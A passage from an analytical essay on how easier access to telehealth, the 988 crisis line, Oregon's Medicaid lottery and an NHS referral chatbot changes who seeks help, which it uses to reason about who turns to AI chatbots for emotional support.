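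A chatbot is much more like the app, since it has no full schedule or nurse to turn people away. Being free probably matters too. Americans who use AI for health information cite speed as a reason more often than cost, but a €25 fee halved the use of a Swedish service that was fast before and after the fee.

Ashwood and colleagues suggested that new demand might grow steadily with convenience. They noted that about 60% of visits to retail clinics (walk-in clinics in shops) were new, and that telehealth was more convenient still. If this pattern extended to chatbots, nearly all their conversations would be new demand. The Swedish apps don't fit the pattern, though, because they were more convenient than retail clinics but had a slightly lower share of new visits.

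A chatbot also usually can't prescribe a drug or refer someone to a specialist, so it is a poor substitute for many visits. It can easily provide reassurance, which may have been all that some of the new Swedish patients needed. Chatbot conversations create no insurance claims, so to calculate a replacement rate, researchers would have to link a company's chat records to the same people's medical records. Even then, they would miss conversations that replaced a talk with a friend.

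### Who made the extra visits

Ateev Mehrotra, a researcher on the Californian study, told the *Boston Globe*, "When you make something more convenient, more people use it." But the new visits counted in claims studies can come from people who already see doctors often. Swedish app users had made almost twice as many clinic visits at age 18 as nonusers born in the same years. They were also more likely to be women and to live in cities.

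American users of on-demand telehealth tend to be younger and healthier than other patients. At Penn, their average age was 38.5, compared with 43.7 for in-person patients, and 82% were women, compared with 64%. They also had fewer serious chronic illnesses. Cuellar and colleagues found a similar difference in illness, but their users were less likely than nonusers to have seen a primary care doctor in the previous year (30% compared with 43%).

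Easy access did not especially attract people who lived far from care. *Access and Quality of Care in Direct-To-Consumer Telemedicine* (Uscher-Pines, Mulcahy and colleagues, 2015) covered 233,915 Californian adults who could use Teladoc through the same public employee system. Only 3,043 of them (1.3%) used it over about a year and a half. Users were no more likely than nonusers to live in rural areas, and there was no clear sign that they more often lived where doctors were scarce.

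All these figures mix marginal users with people who would have gone to a clinic anyway. The Swedish fee comes closer to isolating the marginal users, because it shows who stops using the service when they are charged for it. Consultations fell by about half in every subgroup. Women, city residents and frequent patients accounted for much of the fall, mainly because they had used the apps more before the fee. So making the service free roughly doubled its use and left the mix of users much the same, at least on the characteristics the researchers could measure, which did not include severity.

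The types of visit give some indirect evidence about severity. Of the 55 percentage points of new demand, 24 were single consultations with no follow-up within two weeks, 23 were extra follow-ups, and 7 were first contacts that led to more. Replacement was lowest for skin problems and for reproductive health, which included many contraceptive renewals that midwives would normally handle. The published paper found no increase in complications or hospitalizations, according to Patient Care Online, although its estimates for rare events were imprecise. This supports describing the added demand as low-risk on average. Gustav Kjellsson, a co-author, told the University of Gothenburg's *Online Doctors* that such care is not necessarily unwarranted, since people can't always judge what they need without a doctor and easing worry has value.

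### From coughs to emotional crises

The finding that easier access produces more contacts is the one most likely to apply to emotional support. It is much less safe to assume that the extra contacts will be mild. Most people with a cold recover whether or not they see a doctor, so the visits they skip when access is difficult are mostly unnecessary. Despair doesn't pass as reliably, and shame, which few people feel about a cough, may keep some of the sickest people from asking for help.

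The Swedish study's most relevant evidence on this kind of barrier is its result for sexual health. Among young men, online consultations seemed to lead to more visits to youth and sexual health clinics. Kjellsson suggested that easy access may help people raise sensitive problems. The estimate was imprecise, but it suggests that an anonymous first contact can sometimes bring people into ordinary care. The study grouped mental health problems with vague symptoms and prescription renewals in a broad category, where the replacement rate was similar to the overall rate but statistically uncertain.

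Most studies of telehealth for mental health concern scheduled care. In *Telehealth vs In-Person Outpatient Mental Health Service Use and Spending*, telehealth grew from 2.1% of Medicare's outpatient mental health claims before the pandemic to 42.9% after it, but total claims rose by only about 4%, from 9,033 to 9,395 per 100,000 patients per month. Because many psychiatrists already had no room for new patients, this result can't show how many people would use a service that always had room.

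Telehealth may have made it harder for new patients to find a mental health specialist. In *Mental Health Specialist Telemedicine Uptake and Patient Location*, Jorem, Wilcock and colleagues (2026) followed 17,742 specialists who treated Medicare patients. Those who moved almost entirely to telehealth ended up with relatively fewer new patients than those who used it least, a difference of about 3.6 percentage points. One likely reason is that existing patients could keep their therapist after moving away. The specialists who used telehealth most also treated fewer people with serious mental illness (10.7% of their patients, against 13.9%). But many of them worked in cities and had served different communities before the pandemic, so telehealth may not be the cause.

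For people already in treatment, telehealth often adds visits. *Use of Telemedicine and Quality of Care Among Medicare Enrollees* found that patients with serious mental illness had more visits at practices that went almost fully virtual than at practices that stayed largely in person. Ukert, Lawley and Kum (2024), in *Geographic disparities in telemedicine mental health use by applying three way ANOVA*, studied Texans who had Medicaid because of a disability. Those with a serious mental health diagnosis who used telehealth had 16.6 mental health visits a year, and those who did not had 14.0. About two of the 16.6 were virtual, so the in-person totals were similar. Ukert and colleagues concluded that the virtual visits added to ordinary care, although patients who needed more care may simply have received more visits of both kinds.

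These patients were far sicker than the typical user of an on-demand app, so remote care attracts serious cases as well as mild ones. More contact did not always come with fewer emergencies. In *Association Between Telemedicine Use in Nonmetropolitan Counties and Quality of Care*, people with serious mental illness in counties with heavy use of mental telehealth were more likely to see a specialist at least four times a year, but also about 8% more likely to be hospitalized. The extra contact may have identified people who needed hospital care, or the care may have been less effective.

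Therapy by text message is more like using a chatbot, but its users are selected in other ways. *Behavioral Activation and Depression Symptomatology* describes 10,718 clients of Talkspace, a paid service that connects people with licensed therapists. Among those who gave the information, 79% were 35 or younger, 79% were women and 75% had at least a bachelor's degree. None was under 18. A free chatbot removes the fee that helped select this group, and it can also reach people under 18.

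## Who comes when a crisis line becomes easier to reach

A crisis line is free and open to people of any age, so its users resemble chatbot users more closely than paying therapy clients do. The main US line became easier to reach on July 16, 2022, when 988 replaced the ten-digit number in use since 2005. According to *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* (Aubel, Lund and colleagues, 2026), the change was meant to attract people beyond those with acute suicidal thoughts and to offer an alternative to calling 911 about an emotional crisis.

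The old line was already free and open at all hours, and it had offered online chat since 2013 and texting since 2021, so the new number, 988, removed less friction than it might seem. But people could remember the new number, governments advertised it, and centers got money to hire counselors. Local counselors answered texts and chats in 18 states in July 2022 and in 44 by September 2025. The effects of 988 therefore mostly show what happens when people hear about a service and more counselors are there to answer. They are only indirect evidence of what happens when a service becomes free or a long wait disappears.

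### How much the line grew

GAO gives these monthly volumes for the line's three channels. The bottom row adds them up.

| | July 2022 | September 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 245,905 | 460,264 | 87% |
| Texts | 33,279 | 119,747 | 260% |
| Chats | 75,441 | 92,936 | 23% |
| All contacts | 354,625 | 672,947 | 90% |

July 2022 is an awkward baseline because 988 opened mid-month. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports 277,407 contacts in June 2022, the last full month of the old number. By September 2025, monthly contacts had grown about 2.4-fold from that level. By March 2026, the line had received 23.3 million contacts in all (15.8 million calls, 4.2 million texts and 3.4 million chats). Volume was then 15% higher than a year earlier, even though the government had closed the line's option for LGBTQ+ youth in July 2025.

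Texting grew fastest, but the split between calls and written contacts barely changed because chats lost about as much share as texts gained. Texts and chats together made up 31% of contacts in July 2022 and 32% in September 2025.

These figures count contacts, and one person can make many. Purtle, Mauri and colleagues (2025), in *Use of the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline*, had no data on repeat contacts or users' demographics. They estimated that 1.6% of Americans used 988 in 2024 by assuming that each user makes 1.5 contacts a year, an assumption taken from another service. Some contacts are not requests for help. In Minnesota, 23% of the contacts that local centers answered in 2025 were wrong numbers, pranks and the like (Minnesota Department of Health, *988 Minnesota Lifeline Data*, 2026).

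Not all of the growth is new demand. Only about 200 of the country's 573 hotline centers belonged to the 988 network in 2024, so some people may have switched from another line. State officials also told GAO that natural disasters and high-profile suicides had increased volume, so need may have risen along with access. Nobody has separated new demand from switching in the 988 data, the way the telehealth researchers tried to do in theirs.

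### Callers, chatters and texters

People who write to the line report suicidal thoughts far more often than people who phone it. *Crisis text-line interventions* (Gould, Pisani and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier measurements in which almost 84% of online chatters reported current or recent suicidal thoughts before the chat, compared with an estimated 23% of callers. Typing to a stranger takes less nerve than speaking to one, so this looks like the case where people find it harder to ask for help the sicker they are, and an easier channel attracts sicker people.

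Part of the gap comes from how researchers measured it, though. A form asked all chatters about suicidal thoughts. For calls, monitors listened silently and judged whether the caller was suicidal, so they had nothing to record if neither the caller nor the counselor raised the subject. The monitors also counted only people who were suicidal on the day of the call or the day before, whereas the 84% includes people with recent suicidal thoughts. According to the online publication CrisisTalk, about two-thirds of chatters report suicidal thoughts within the last 24 hours, which is a fairer comparison with the 23%. The calls and chats also date from different years.

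Transcripts give some idea of how many suicidal people a monitor would miss. Researchers coded 1,034 Lifeline chats from 2015, and 869 of the people (84%) had reported current or recent suicidal thoughts on a form before the chat. Counselors assessed suicide risk in only 67.7% of their chats. If suicidal thoughts came up only when a counselor assessed the risk, and everyone then answered truthfully, a monitor who saw the conversations but not the forms would have counted about 588 suicidal people, or 57% of everyone who chatted. Some people must have raised the subject themselves, so a real monitor would have found more.

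If the same correction applies to the two-thirds of chatters with thoughts in the last 24 hours, the monitor's count comes to about

0.67 × 0.677 ≈ 0.45

which is still twice the figure for callers. This is a rough calculation, but it suggests that measurement explains a good part of the gap and not all of it.

Age probably explains some of the rest. The median chatter in the coded transcripts was 21. Among people who used Crisis Text Line, a separate texting service that joined the Lifeline network in 2022, about three quarters of those who gave their age were under 25, and 10.3% were 13 or younger. Young people are more willing to discuss serious problems online than by phone, according to research that Gould and colleagues cite. Heather Kam of Vibrant Emotional Health, the nonprofit that runs the Lifeline, said that chat reaches younger people with more acute needs who might not otherwise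 use a crisis service. If Kam is right, many chatters are marginal users, but no one has measured how many would have phoned if they couldn't chat. In interviews with researchers, counselors at the Veterans Crisis Line disagreed about whether callers and chatters differed in risk.

The written channels' share of 988 contacts hardly changed after 2022, so a shift from phone to text can't have changed the overall severity of users' problems much. Any larger change would have to come from a change in severity among the people using each channel.

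The Crisis Text Line study also leaves out the people in the most immediate danger. Gould and colleagues analyzed surveys from 85,877 texters, 22.5% of the 380,850 who had contacted the service for themselves over a year. Nearly 90% of the suicidal texters in the sample said the conversation had helped, but the service did not survey texters for whom it had called emergency services.

### How distressed 988's users are

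In June 2023, Jonathan Purtle and colleagues surveyed US adults about the 988 crisis line, which had launched about a year earlier. Aubel and colleagues report that 6% of people with serious psychological distress in the past month had used the line for themselves, compared with 0.2% of people with no distress, a 30-fold difference. As an illustration with invented shares, if 10% of adults were seriously distressed and 50% had no distress, a group of 1,000 adults would include 100 distressed people and 500 with no distress. Six of the distressed people would have used the line, compared with one of those with no distress.

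Making the line easy to reach clearly did not fill it with people who had nothing wrong, but 94% of people in serious distress had never used it. More of them had heard of 988 than people without distress had (47% against 40%), but fewer said they would be very likely to use it in a future crisis (22% against 26%). Not knowing the number can't explain their lower willingness to use it. More likely explanations are the worries about police and hospitals that come up in polls, or doubt that a call would help. Wise (2026), in *Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?*, puts use at fewer than one in five people in crisis. That figure is higher than 6%, but it still means most people in crisis don't use the line.

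In Aubel and colleagues' November 2024 survey of 3,531 Californians, only 26.5% had heard of the 988 crisis line, falling to 20.3% among those aged 60 and over. After reading a description of it, 71.5% said they would be at least somewhat likely to contact it if they or someone they knew were in crisis. The share who said they would be very unlikely to do so was highest among people with household incomes below $50,000, at 20.7%.

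Most contacts with the line are not emergencies. Minnesota's counselors recorded anxiety as the most common need in 2025, followed by depression and then suicide. They referred 3% of genuine contacts to a mobile crisis team and about 0.5% to 911, and 96% needed no further service. These low referral rates are compatible with Purtle's survey, because people can be far more distressed than the average adult without being in immediate danger. Counselors recorded an age for just over half of the people, and 23% of those were under 18.

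Neither source separates people who used the line only because it became easier to reach from those who would have dialed the old number anyway. To tell them apart, researchers would need to compare the line's users before and after July 2022.

### Before and after the new number

There appears to be no published national comparison of the share of contacts involving suicidal thoughts before and after the launch. The closest data are in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024), a paper from Vibrant that gives quarterly counts of a narrower category, calls at imminent risk. A caller is at imminent risk if the counselor believes the caller is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves unless someone acts. Usually this means the caller wants to die, intends to and has the means.

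Some centers sent these counts to Vibrant voluntarily. The table combines Drapeau's quarterly figures into the year before the launch (July 2021 to June 2022) and the year after (July 2022 to June 2023). Backup centers take calls that local centers don't answer in time.

| Share of answered calls | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Local centers, imminent risk | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| Local centers, suicide attempt in progress | 0.7% | 1.4% |
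| Backup centers, imminent risk | 2.8% | 4.8% |
| Backup centers, suicide attempt in progress | 0.8% | 0.8% |

If the new callers had all been at low risk, the share in every row should have fallen as calls increased. None fell by much, and two rose sharply. Taken at face value, the table means that high-risk people made up at least as large a share of the new callers as of the old ones, and that high-risk calls increased along with total calls.

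The changes in the table may be misleading. The number of local centers sending data dropped from 84 to 23 over the two years, while the number of backup centers rose from 9 to 15, so the two columns cover partly different sets of centers. Centers also differ widely in how they judge risk. In 2007, one sent emergency services on 0.5% of its calls and another on 8.5%. A few centers joining or leaving could therefore produce any of the changes in the table. The share of imminent-risk calls at local centers was also falling before 988, from 5.1% in early 2020 to 2.1% in spring 2022, and it fell again to 1.7% in the summer of 2023. The counts also leave out texts and chats, where suicidal thoughts are more common.

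The table does offer weak evidence against the idea that a well-advertised number brings in only people with mild problems. *Loneliness and emotional support helpline use in Spain*, which covers 20 years of records from one helpline, provides similar evidence. Suicidal contacts were a small share of the total, but that share was highest in the most recent years. The researchers could not tell whether this was because need had grown, the helpline had become better known or staff had changed how they kept records.

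### More suicidal thoughts, fewer attempts in progress

Boys Town, a nonprofit for children and families that runs its own national hotline, published more recent counts in *More People Are Reaching Out Before the Point of Crisis* (2026). Its counselors handled 7,657 contacts involving suicidal thoughts from January to July 2025 and 12,526 in the same months of 2026, a rise of 64%. Contacts during a suicide attempt fell 24%, from 273 to 208. For every 100 contacts involving suicidal thoughts, there were 3.6 during an attempt in 2025 and 1.7 in 2026.

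Boys Town's preferred explanation, given in the title, is that people are asking for help earlier. If so, making help easier to reach would bring in many more people with serious problems, while the most extreme cases would become rarer because some people would get help before they reached that point. Dividing users into just mild and severe would miss this, because someone with suicidal thoughts and no plan is severe by the standards of most services but mild compared with someone who has already taken an overdose.

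These figures are only partial evidence of what happens when a crisis line becomes easier to reach. Boys Town reported no change that made its hotline easier to reach between the two years, so the growth may have come from something else, such as publicity, referrals from chatbots or people switching from other lines. It also gave no total for all contacts, so the share involving suicide could have risen or fallen. The drop in attempts is larger than chance would usually produce with counts of this size, but it occurred in only five of the seven months, and Boys Town says the data do not connect the two trends.

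Men and boys account for a disproportionate part of the growth. Their share of contacts involving suicidal thoughts rose from 32.2% in 2025 to 36.7% in 2026. That works out to roughly 2,470 contacts in the first year and 4,600 in the second, an increase of about 86%. The mix of users can evidently change within a year, even on a hotline that has been running for decades.

### Suicide deaths after the launch

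If 988 prevented suicides, some of the people it reached must have been at real risk of dying, whatever the average contact looks like. In April 2026 Vishal Patel of Harvard Medical School and colleagues published a research letter on this question in the medical journal *JAMA*. As HealthDay's *Launch of 988 lifeline tied to drop in suicides in teens* describes, they used quarterly US death records for people aged 15 to 34. They projected the trend from 1999 to June 2022 forward to December 2024 and compared the projection with the deaths that occurred. (Some news reports, such as PBS's *988 hotline linked to thousands of fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* (2026), gave the ages as 15 to 23.)

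There were 35,529 suicides, 4,372 (11%) fewer than the projected 39,901. The gap was larger where use of the line grew most. In the ten states with the largest increases, counselors answered 80,338 calls per month after the launch, up from 32,635, and suicides were 18.2% below the projection, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *988 lifeline tied to 11% drop in youth suicide deaths*. In the ten states with the smallest increases, suicides were 10.6% below the projection, according to AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026).

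An effect of this size is conceivable. The line received about 16.3 million contacts over the same 30 months, so it would have had to prevent one death among young people for every 3,700 contacts.

PolicyLab's *Meeting Adolescents' Mental Health Needs Through 988 and Crisis Support* (2026), from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, calls the difference between states a dose-response pattern, meaning that more of the treatment goes with more of the effect, but acknowledges that this doesn't prove causation. The pattern is less regular than the term suggests. The national fall was 11.0%. If the ten states where use grew most had even a tenth of the expected deaths, the thirty or so states in the middle must have averaged a fall of about 10%, no more than the states where use grew least. So any effect appears only in the states where use grew most. Even the states with the least growth had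 nearly the full national decline, so something besides the number of calls was likely lowering suicides everywhere.

KFF notes that other crisis services expanded at the same time, which is one of several possible explanations. Compared with 2022, mobile crisis teams handled 40% more cases, and volume more than doubled at crisis stabilization centers, where people can stay briefly instead of going to a hospital. States that promoted 988 hardest may also have spent the most on these services.

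The projection is another weak point. The suicide rate among people aged 10 to 24 rose by 62% between 2007 and 2021, and continuing that trend predicts many deaths. If the rise was about to end anyway, the difference would be wrongly attributed to 988. To check whether the pandemic had distorted the trend, Patel and colleagues left that period out, and deaths were still lower than expected. They also found that suicides among people aged 65 and over were 4.5% below their own projection, according to the news digest *Since the 988 suicide and crisis lifeline rollout in 2022*. If that 4.5% reflects general causes that affected the young equally, 6.5 points of the drop among the young remain, or about 2,600 deaths. This could underestimate 988's effect, since older people can call 988 too, or overestimate it, since something else may have helped the young in particular.

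The letter makes it plausible that 988 reached some people who would otherwise have died. It doesn't establish how many, and it can't show whether they were people who called only because 988 was easier to reach or people who would have called the old number and waited longer for an answer.

### What counselors do that a chatbot may not

Chatbots and crisis lines may attract similar people, but a crisis line has trained staff for the most severe cases. Staffing is also the main limit on how many people it can help, a limit chatbots mostly don't have. When texts and chats surged in June and July 2024, waits lengthened and answer rates dropped. Over the whole period from July 2022, the monthly share of chats answered ranged from about 70% to 99%. In September 2025 counselors answered about 90% of calls, so roughly 46,000 callers that month hung up or were disconnected first. About three in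 four centers reported staff shortages in a 2025 survey that KFF cites.

Counselors are supposed to find out how much danger a person is in. At Crisis Text Line, they rate each texter's risk on a four-step scale: thoughts of suicide, a plan, access to the means, and a plan to act within 24 hours. A person at the highest step has also reported the other three. A chatbot can ask the same questions, but a general-purpose one may have no fixed procedure requiring it to, and someone who opened it for help with homework may never mention suicide.

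Human counselors don't always ask either, as the 2015 transcripts show, and they haven't always acted. Researchers who listened to calls at US crisis centers in 2003 and 2004 heard 33 suicide attempts in progress. The centers sent emergency services to only six. Drapeau credits that finding with prompting the Lifeline to write guidelines for callers at imminent risk. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016) uses reports collected in 2012 from 132 counselors on 491 imminent-risk calls. According to Drapeau's summary, help was sent in 76.8% of the attempts in progress. The two samples differ, but outside researchers could find the earlier failure because they could listen to the calls, and the network could then change what its counselors did.

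Local centers that reported to Vibrant sent emergency services on 2.0% of calls overall. The Lifeline's policy treats this as a last resort, for people who can't or won't keep themselves safe or who have already begun an attempt. In the 2012 reports, counselors sent emergency services with the caller's agreement on 19.1% of imminent-risk calls and without it on 24.6%. Some centers also make follow-up calls. Of the suicidal callers whom researchers interviewed about these calls, 80% said the calls had stopped them from killing themselves. This is self-reported, and people who agree to an interview may be more grateful than those who don't.

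Boys Town notes that ChatGPT and other chatbots can recognize talk of suicide and tell the user to contact 988, but the user still has to make the call. If someone chose the chatbot because they were afraid a counselor would send the police, it is referring them to the service they were avoiding.

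## What sudden openings and closings of access show

Researchers can't tell from the 988 records which callers would have dialed the old number anyway. They could if the line had become easier to reach for only some people, for reasons unrelated to how those people felt. An access shock (a sudden opening or closing of a source of help that users did not cause) sometimes allows that comparison. The Social Security office closings were one such shock, and lotteries and staggered launches are others.

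### How a shock identifies marginal users

Suppose a free counseling chat opens to 1,000 people chosen at random from a list of 2,000. Of the 1,000 without the chat, 100 get help somewhere, and their average PHQ-4 score is 7. Of the 1,000 with it, 300 get help, and their average score is 6. Because chance alone separates the two groups, about 100 of the 300 would have found help anyway, with an average score of about 7. The other 200 are marginal users, and their average score is

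(300 × 6 − 100 × 7) / (300 − 100) = 5.5

Researchers can calculate this without knowing who the 200 people are, but they have to assume that nobody stopped seeking help because the chat opened, and that the chat had not yet changed anyone's score.

A survey of the 300 users would find only the average of 6. It could ask what they would have done without the chat, but as with telehealth, people are poor judges of that. Comparing users with nonusers can mislead even more. *The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment* (Finkelstein, Taubman and colleagues, 2012) studied a lottery for health coverage. Comparing insured people with uninsured people made insurance appear to worsen health, because sicker people had been more likely to get insured. Comparing people who won the lottery with those who didn't showed that insurance improved self-reported health.

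A sudden change in access shows only how people respond when the barrier that changed was what determined whether they sought help. A fall in price won't bring in someone who stays away out of shame. If only a few people gain access, the change also can't show what would happen if everyone did and the queues grew. People who have come to rely on a service may lose more when it closes than newcomers gain when it opens, so the effects of a closing are not simply those of an opening in reverse.

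### The Oregon lottery

In 2004, Oregon closed one of its Medicaid programs for low-income adults to new members. In early 2008 the state had enough money to add 10,000 people and expected far more to apply, so it opened a waiting list for five weeks. Anyone could join by phone, fax or mail, online, or in person. The form was short, and the state did not yet check whether people qualified. Almost 90,000 people signed up.

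In eight drawings between March and September 2008, the state selected 35,169 people from 29,664 households. Winning households had 45 days to apply. About 60% of winners sent in applications. The state rejected about half of those, mainly because the applicants' recent income was too high, so about 30% of winners enrolled.

Some people who lost the lottery got Medicaid in other ways, for example through pregnancy or disability. Winning therefore raised the share of people with coverage by only about 25 percentage points, or about 29 points among those who answered the researchers' main survey. To find the effect of coverage itself, Finkelstein and colleagues in effect divided the difference between winners and losers by the difference in coverage. Winners reported 0.314 more outpatient visits over six months than losers did, so the effect per newly covered person was

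0.314 / 0.29 ≈ 1.08

Losers averaged 1.91 visits, so coverage raised visits by more than half. It also raised the chance of a hospital stay by 2.1 percentage points, or about 30%. Use was no higher in a smaller, earlier survey about six months after coverage began, so the increase does not look like a brief rush of postponed appointments.

These estimates describe the marginal users, the people who had coverage only because they won the lottery. People on the lottery list were already in poor health. Among the losers surveyed, 18% had at some time been diagnosed with diabetes and 56% had depression, compared with 7% and 28% of American adults in general. The marginal users were in even worse health than the list as a whole, and were older, less educated and more likely to be white. The income rule explains some of this, because it removed better-off winners. But the lottery is a clear case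 in which easier access brought in people with serious needs. It can't show how sick the people who never joined the list were, or what would have happened if someone had helped the 40% of winners who never sent in the form.

Health insurance coverage raised the share of people who screened negative for depression by 7.8 percentage points. NBER's *Oregon Health Insurance Experiment* (2022), a summary of the research, reports that over the first one to two years, depression fell but there was no statistically significant change in physical health.

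Some of the benefit may have come from knowing that care was available. In a survey about a month after the state approved their coverage, lottery winners had not yet used more care than losers, but they already rated their health better. The gap was about two-thirds as large as it later became. That survey did not include the depression questions, and some of the improvement could be the pleasure of winning. If the effect is real, an always-available chatbot might reassure even people who rarely open it, though the Oregon study did not test this.

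### Sicker people, less urgent visits

Gaining Medicaid through a lottery increased people's emergency visits by about 40%. *Medicaid Increases Emergency-Department Use* (Taubman, Allen and colleagues, 2014) used records from 12 Portland-area hospitals for about 25,000 people on the lottery list. Over 18 months, people who lost the lottery averaged 1.02 emergency visits, and coverage added 0.41 visits per person. Many policymakers had expected Medicaid to reduce emergency visits, because people who can afford a doctor have less reason to go to a hospital with a sore throat.

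The researchers sorted visits by how urgent the final diagnosis usually is. (The method leaves 19% of visits unclassified.)

| Type of visit | Example | Share of losers' visits | Change per newly covered person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, not preventable | Irregular heartbeat | 21% | No clear change |
| Emergency, preventable with earlier care | Asthma attack | 7% | Small increase |
| Urgent, but a regular doctor could treat it | Ear infection | 34% | +0.18 visits |
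| Not urgent | Sore throat | 19% | +0.12 visits |

The last two rows account for nearly three quarters of the added visits. Coverage had no detectable effect on emergency visits that ended in a hospital admission.

The marginal users were sicker than other people on the list, yet most of their extra emergency visits were for minor problems. A person with diabetes and depression can also get an ear infection. Similarly, a severely ill person may mostly ask an AI about small things, so a company that classified only conversations could underestimate how ill its users are. Researchers have to assess the people as well as their visits or conversations to learn how ill and vulnerable they are.

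People who gained Medicaid through the lottery went to both doctors and the emergency room more often, so on balance doctor visits did not replace emergency visits. But Medicaid made both kinds of care free, while a free chatbot doesn't change the price of either. It might reduce emergency visits, or increase them by advising people to go.

The earlier mail survey had found no clear change in emergency visits, but it covered only six months and relied on people's memories. The hospital records covered 18 months and included everyone who went to one of the 12 hospitals.

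### A chatbot at the entrance to talking therapy

The closest AI case comes from NHS Talking Therapies, England's public service for anxiety and depression. People can refer themselves to it without seeing a doctor, usually through a web form. The company Limbic makes a chatbot that appears on a local service's website, asks about symptoms and completes the referral. The chatbot makes it easier to ask for help, but human therapists provide the treatment.

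Limbic's *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI* covers 129,400 patients and matches 14 services that had introduced the chatbot with 14 similar services that used a web form. It reports that referrals rose by 15% at the services with the chatbot and by 6% at the others.

If the services with the chatbot would also have grown by 6% without it, every 100 earlier referrals would have become 106. They became 115 with the chatbot, so about 9 of the 115 (8%) were new demand. The rest would have come anyway, many of them through the web form the chatbot replaced. Most of the chatbot's users were therefore not marginal users, and a profile of everyone who used it would mainly describe people who already knew how to get help.

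Even the 8% is uncertain. Services chose whether to adopt the chatbot, and those that did may also have been making other efforts to attract patients. With only 14 services on each side, one or two that grew for local reasons could account for much of the difference. Staff at Limbic, which sells the chatbot, also wrote the study. The result is still plausible, because the chatbot was open outside office hours and took less effort than finding a form, but the study provides much weaker evidence than a lottery would.

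Referrals from some groups grew much faster than total referrals. They rose by 179% among nonbinary people and 29% among ethnic minorities, including 39% among Asian and 40% among Black patients. Because the nonbinary group is small, its large percentage increase may represent few people. If 100 nonbinary people had referred themselves before, a 179% increase would add 179 people, while 15% growth in a group of 50,000 would add 7,500. The increase could also partly reflect better record keeping, if the chatbot asked about gender identity more consistently than the older forms did.

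The result for ethnic minorities involves more people but changes the mix of users only modestly. If minorities had made up 20% of referrals before, and their referrals grew by 29% while total referrals grew by 15%, their share would have risen to about 22%.

Limbic attributes the gains partly to the absence of a human who might judge the patient. A commentary published with the study in *Nature Medicine*, *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals* (Sin, 2024), points out that the web form had no human either. Sin suggests that the chatbot may instead have kept people company through a long list of upsetting questions that they would otherwise have abandoned. In *LGBTQ+ experiences of accessing NHS adult mental health services during COVID-19*, bisexual and gender-minority patients said they preferred self-referral because it was anonymous and let them avoid judgment. That supports self-referral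 in general, whether by chatbot or form.

### Were the added patients more or less ill?

Neither Limbic's summary nor Sin's commentary reports whether the added patients had more or less severe symptoms than the others. A related study by the company, *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2023), provides partial evidence. It compared 21,568 patients who came through the chatbot with 43,294 who came to the same nine services by phone, web form or a doctor's referral. It measured severity by the "step" of treatment patients received, with higher steps being more intensive. Chatbot patients averaged 1.5 and the others 1.69, so the chatbot's users were slightly less ill.

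This compares two ways of entering a service, though, and most people who used the chatbot would probably have come without it. Those who would not have come otherwise could be milder or sicker than the average chatbot patient. Comparing whole services before and after they introduced the chatbot would be more useful, but any change would be hard to detect. If 8% of patients were new and needed treatment one step less intensive than everyone else, the service's average treatment intensity would fall by only 0.08 steps.

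In early 2007 a new talking therapy service in Newham, a diverse part of London, began to accept people without a doctor's referral. Clark, Layard and colleagues (2009), in *Improving access to psychological therapy*, found no significant difference in depression or anxiety scores between people who referred themselves and those referred by a doctor. The self-referrers had also been ill for just as long, with a median of 4 years, compared with 3 for those referred by a doctor.

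Of the self-referrers, 13% had social phobia, an intense fear of being judged by other people, compared with 3% of doctors' referrals. Obsessive-compulsive disorder was also more common among self-referrers (8% against 3%), and more of them were Black (22.2% against 15.9%). A person with social phobia may find it very hard to describe the problem to a doctor, so the illness itself seems to create a barrier to referral. Doctors might also overlook the condition. The comparison covers only 203 self-referrers, and some of them could have gone to a doctor instead, but it doesn't support the idea that allowing self-referral mainly brings in people with trivial problems.

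Sin warns that online referral may still miss people with more severe symptoms, people in poverty and people without internet access. The Limbic results can't rule this out, because a service can gain patients in every ethnic group while the sickest people stay away. Belonging to a minority is also not the same as being vulnerable. The study shows that making referral easier can change who comes, but it didn't measure isolation or psychotic illness.

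The NHS setting also has a safeguard that general-purpose chatbots mostly lack. According to *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness*, Limbic's chatbot directs people who report suicidal intent or another acute risk to emergency services. It also alerts the local service, so a clinician learns about the most urgent patients, however severe the added patients' problems are overall.

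### When access closes

In July 2025 the US government ended the option on the 988 crisis line that connected young LGBTQ+ people with specially trained counselors. The option had handled about 10% of the line's contacts. Young people could still reach 988's other counselors, so the change removed only the specialized service.

The line's 15% growth in the year to March 2026 can't show what these young people did next. If all of them had moved to the general line, ordinary growth would have turned every 100 earlier contacts into 115. If all of them had stopped making contact, contacts from everyone else would have had to grow from 90 to 115, or by 28%. Both are possible on a line that was expanding quickly. LGBTQ+ people's greater worry about police is a reason to suspect that some did not switch, but it doesn't show how many.

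The number of people lost when the option closed and the severity of their problems are therefore unknown. The closing shows only that the people affected were vulnerable, because the option was designed for a young group. Researchers could learn more by comparing places where the option had handled a large share of contacts with places where it had handled a small one. They would need local contact counts by age from 988 and other helplines, along with data on hospital visits for self-harm.

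AI companies have also cut off access to some features and models. The companion app Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, Character.AI later restricted what minors could do on its service, and OpenAI has retired ChatGPT models to which some users had grown attached. There appears to be no published estimate of how many users then sought help elsewhere, how ill they were, or whether they ended up better or worse off. Posts by upset users show that these changes hurt some people, but not how many, because users who were indifferent or relieved had less reason to post.

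When a company retires a model, users can usually open its successor on the same screen, so they mostly lose a familiar personality. An age limit comes closer to cutting off access, and it allows the same kind of comparison as the Swedish telehealth fee that began at 20. Researchers could compare people just under 18 with people just over it, before and after the rule, to see whether use of other chatbots, helplines and clinics changes at 18. Users who give false ages would weaken the comparison, and researchers would have to separate the rule's effects from those of everything else that changes at 18.

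### How to study an outage or a staggered launch

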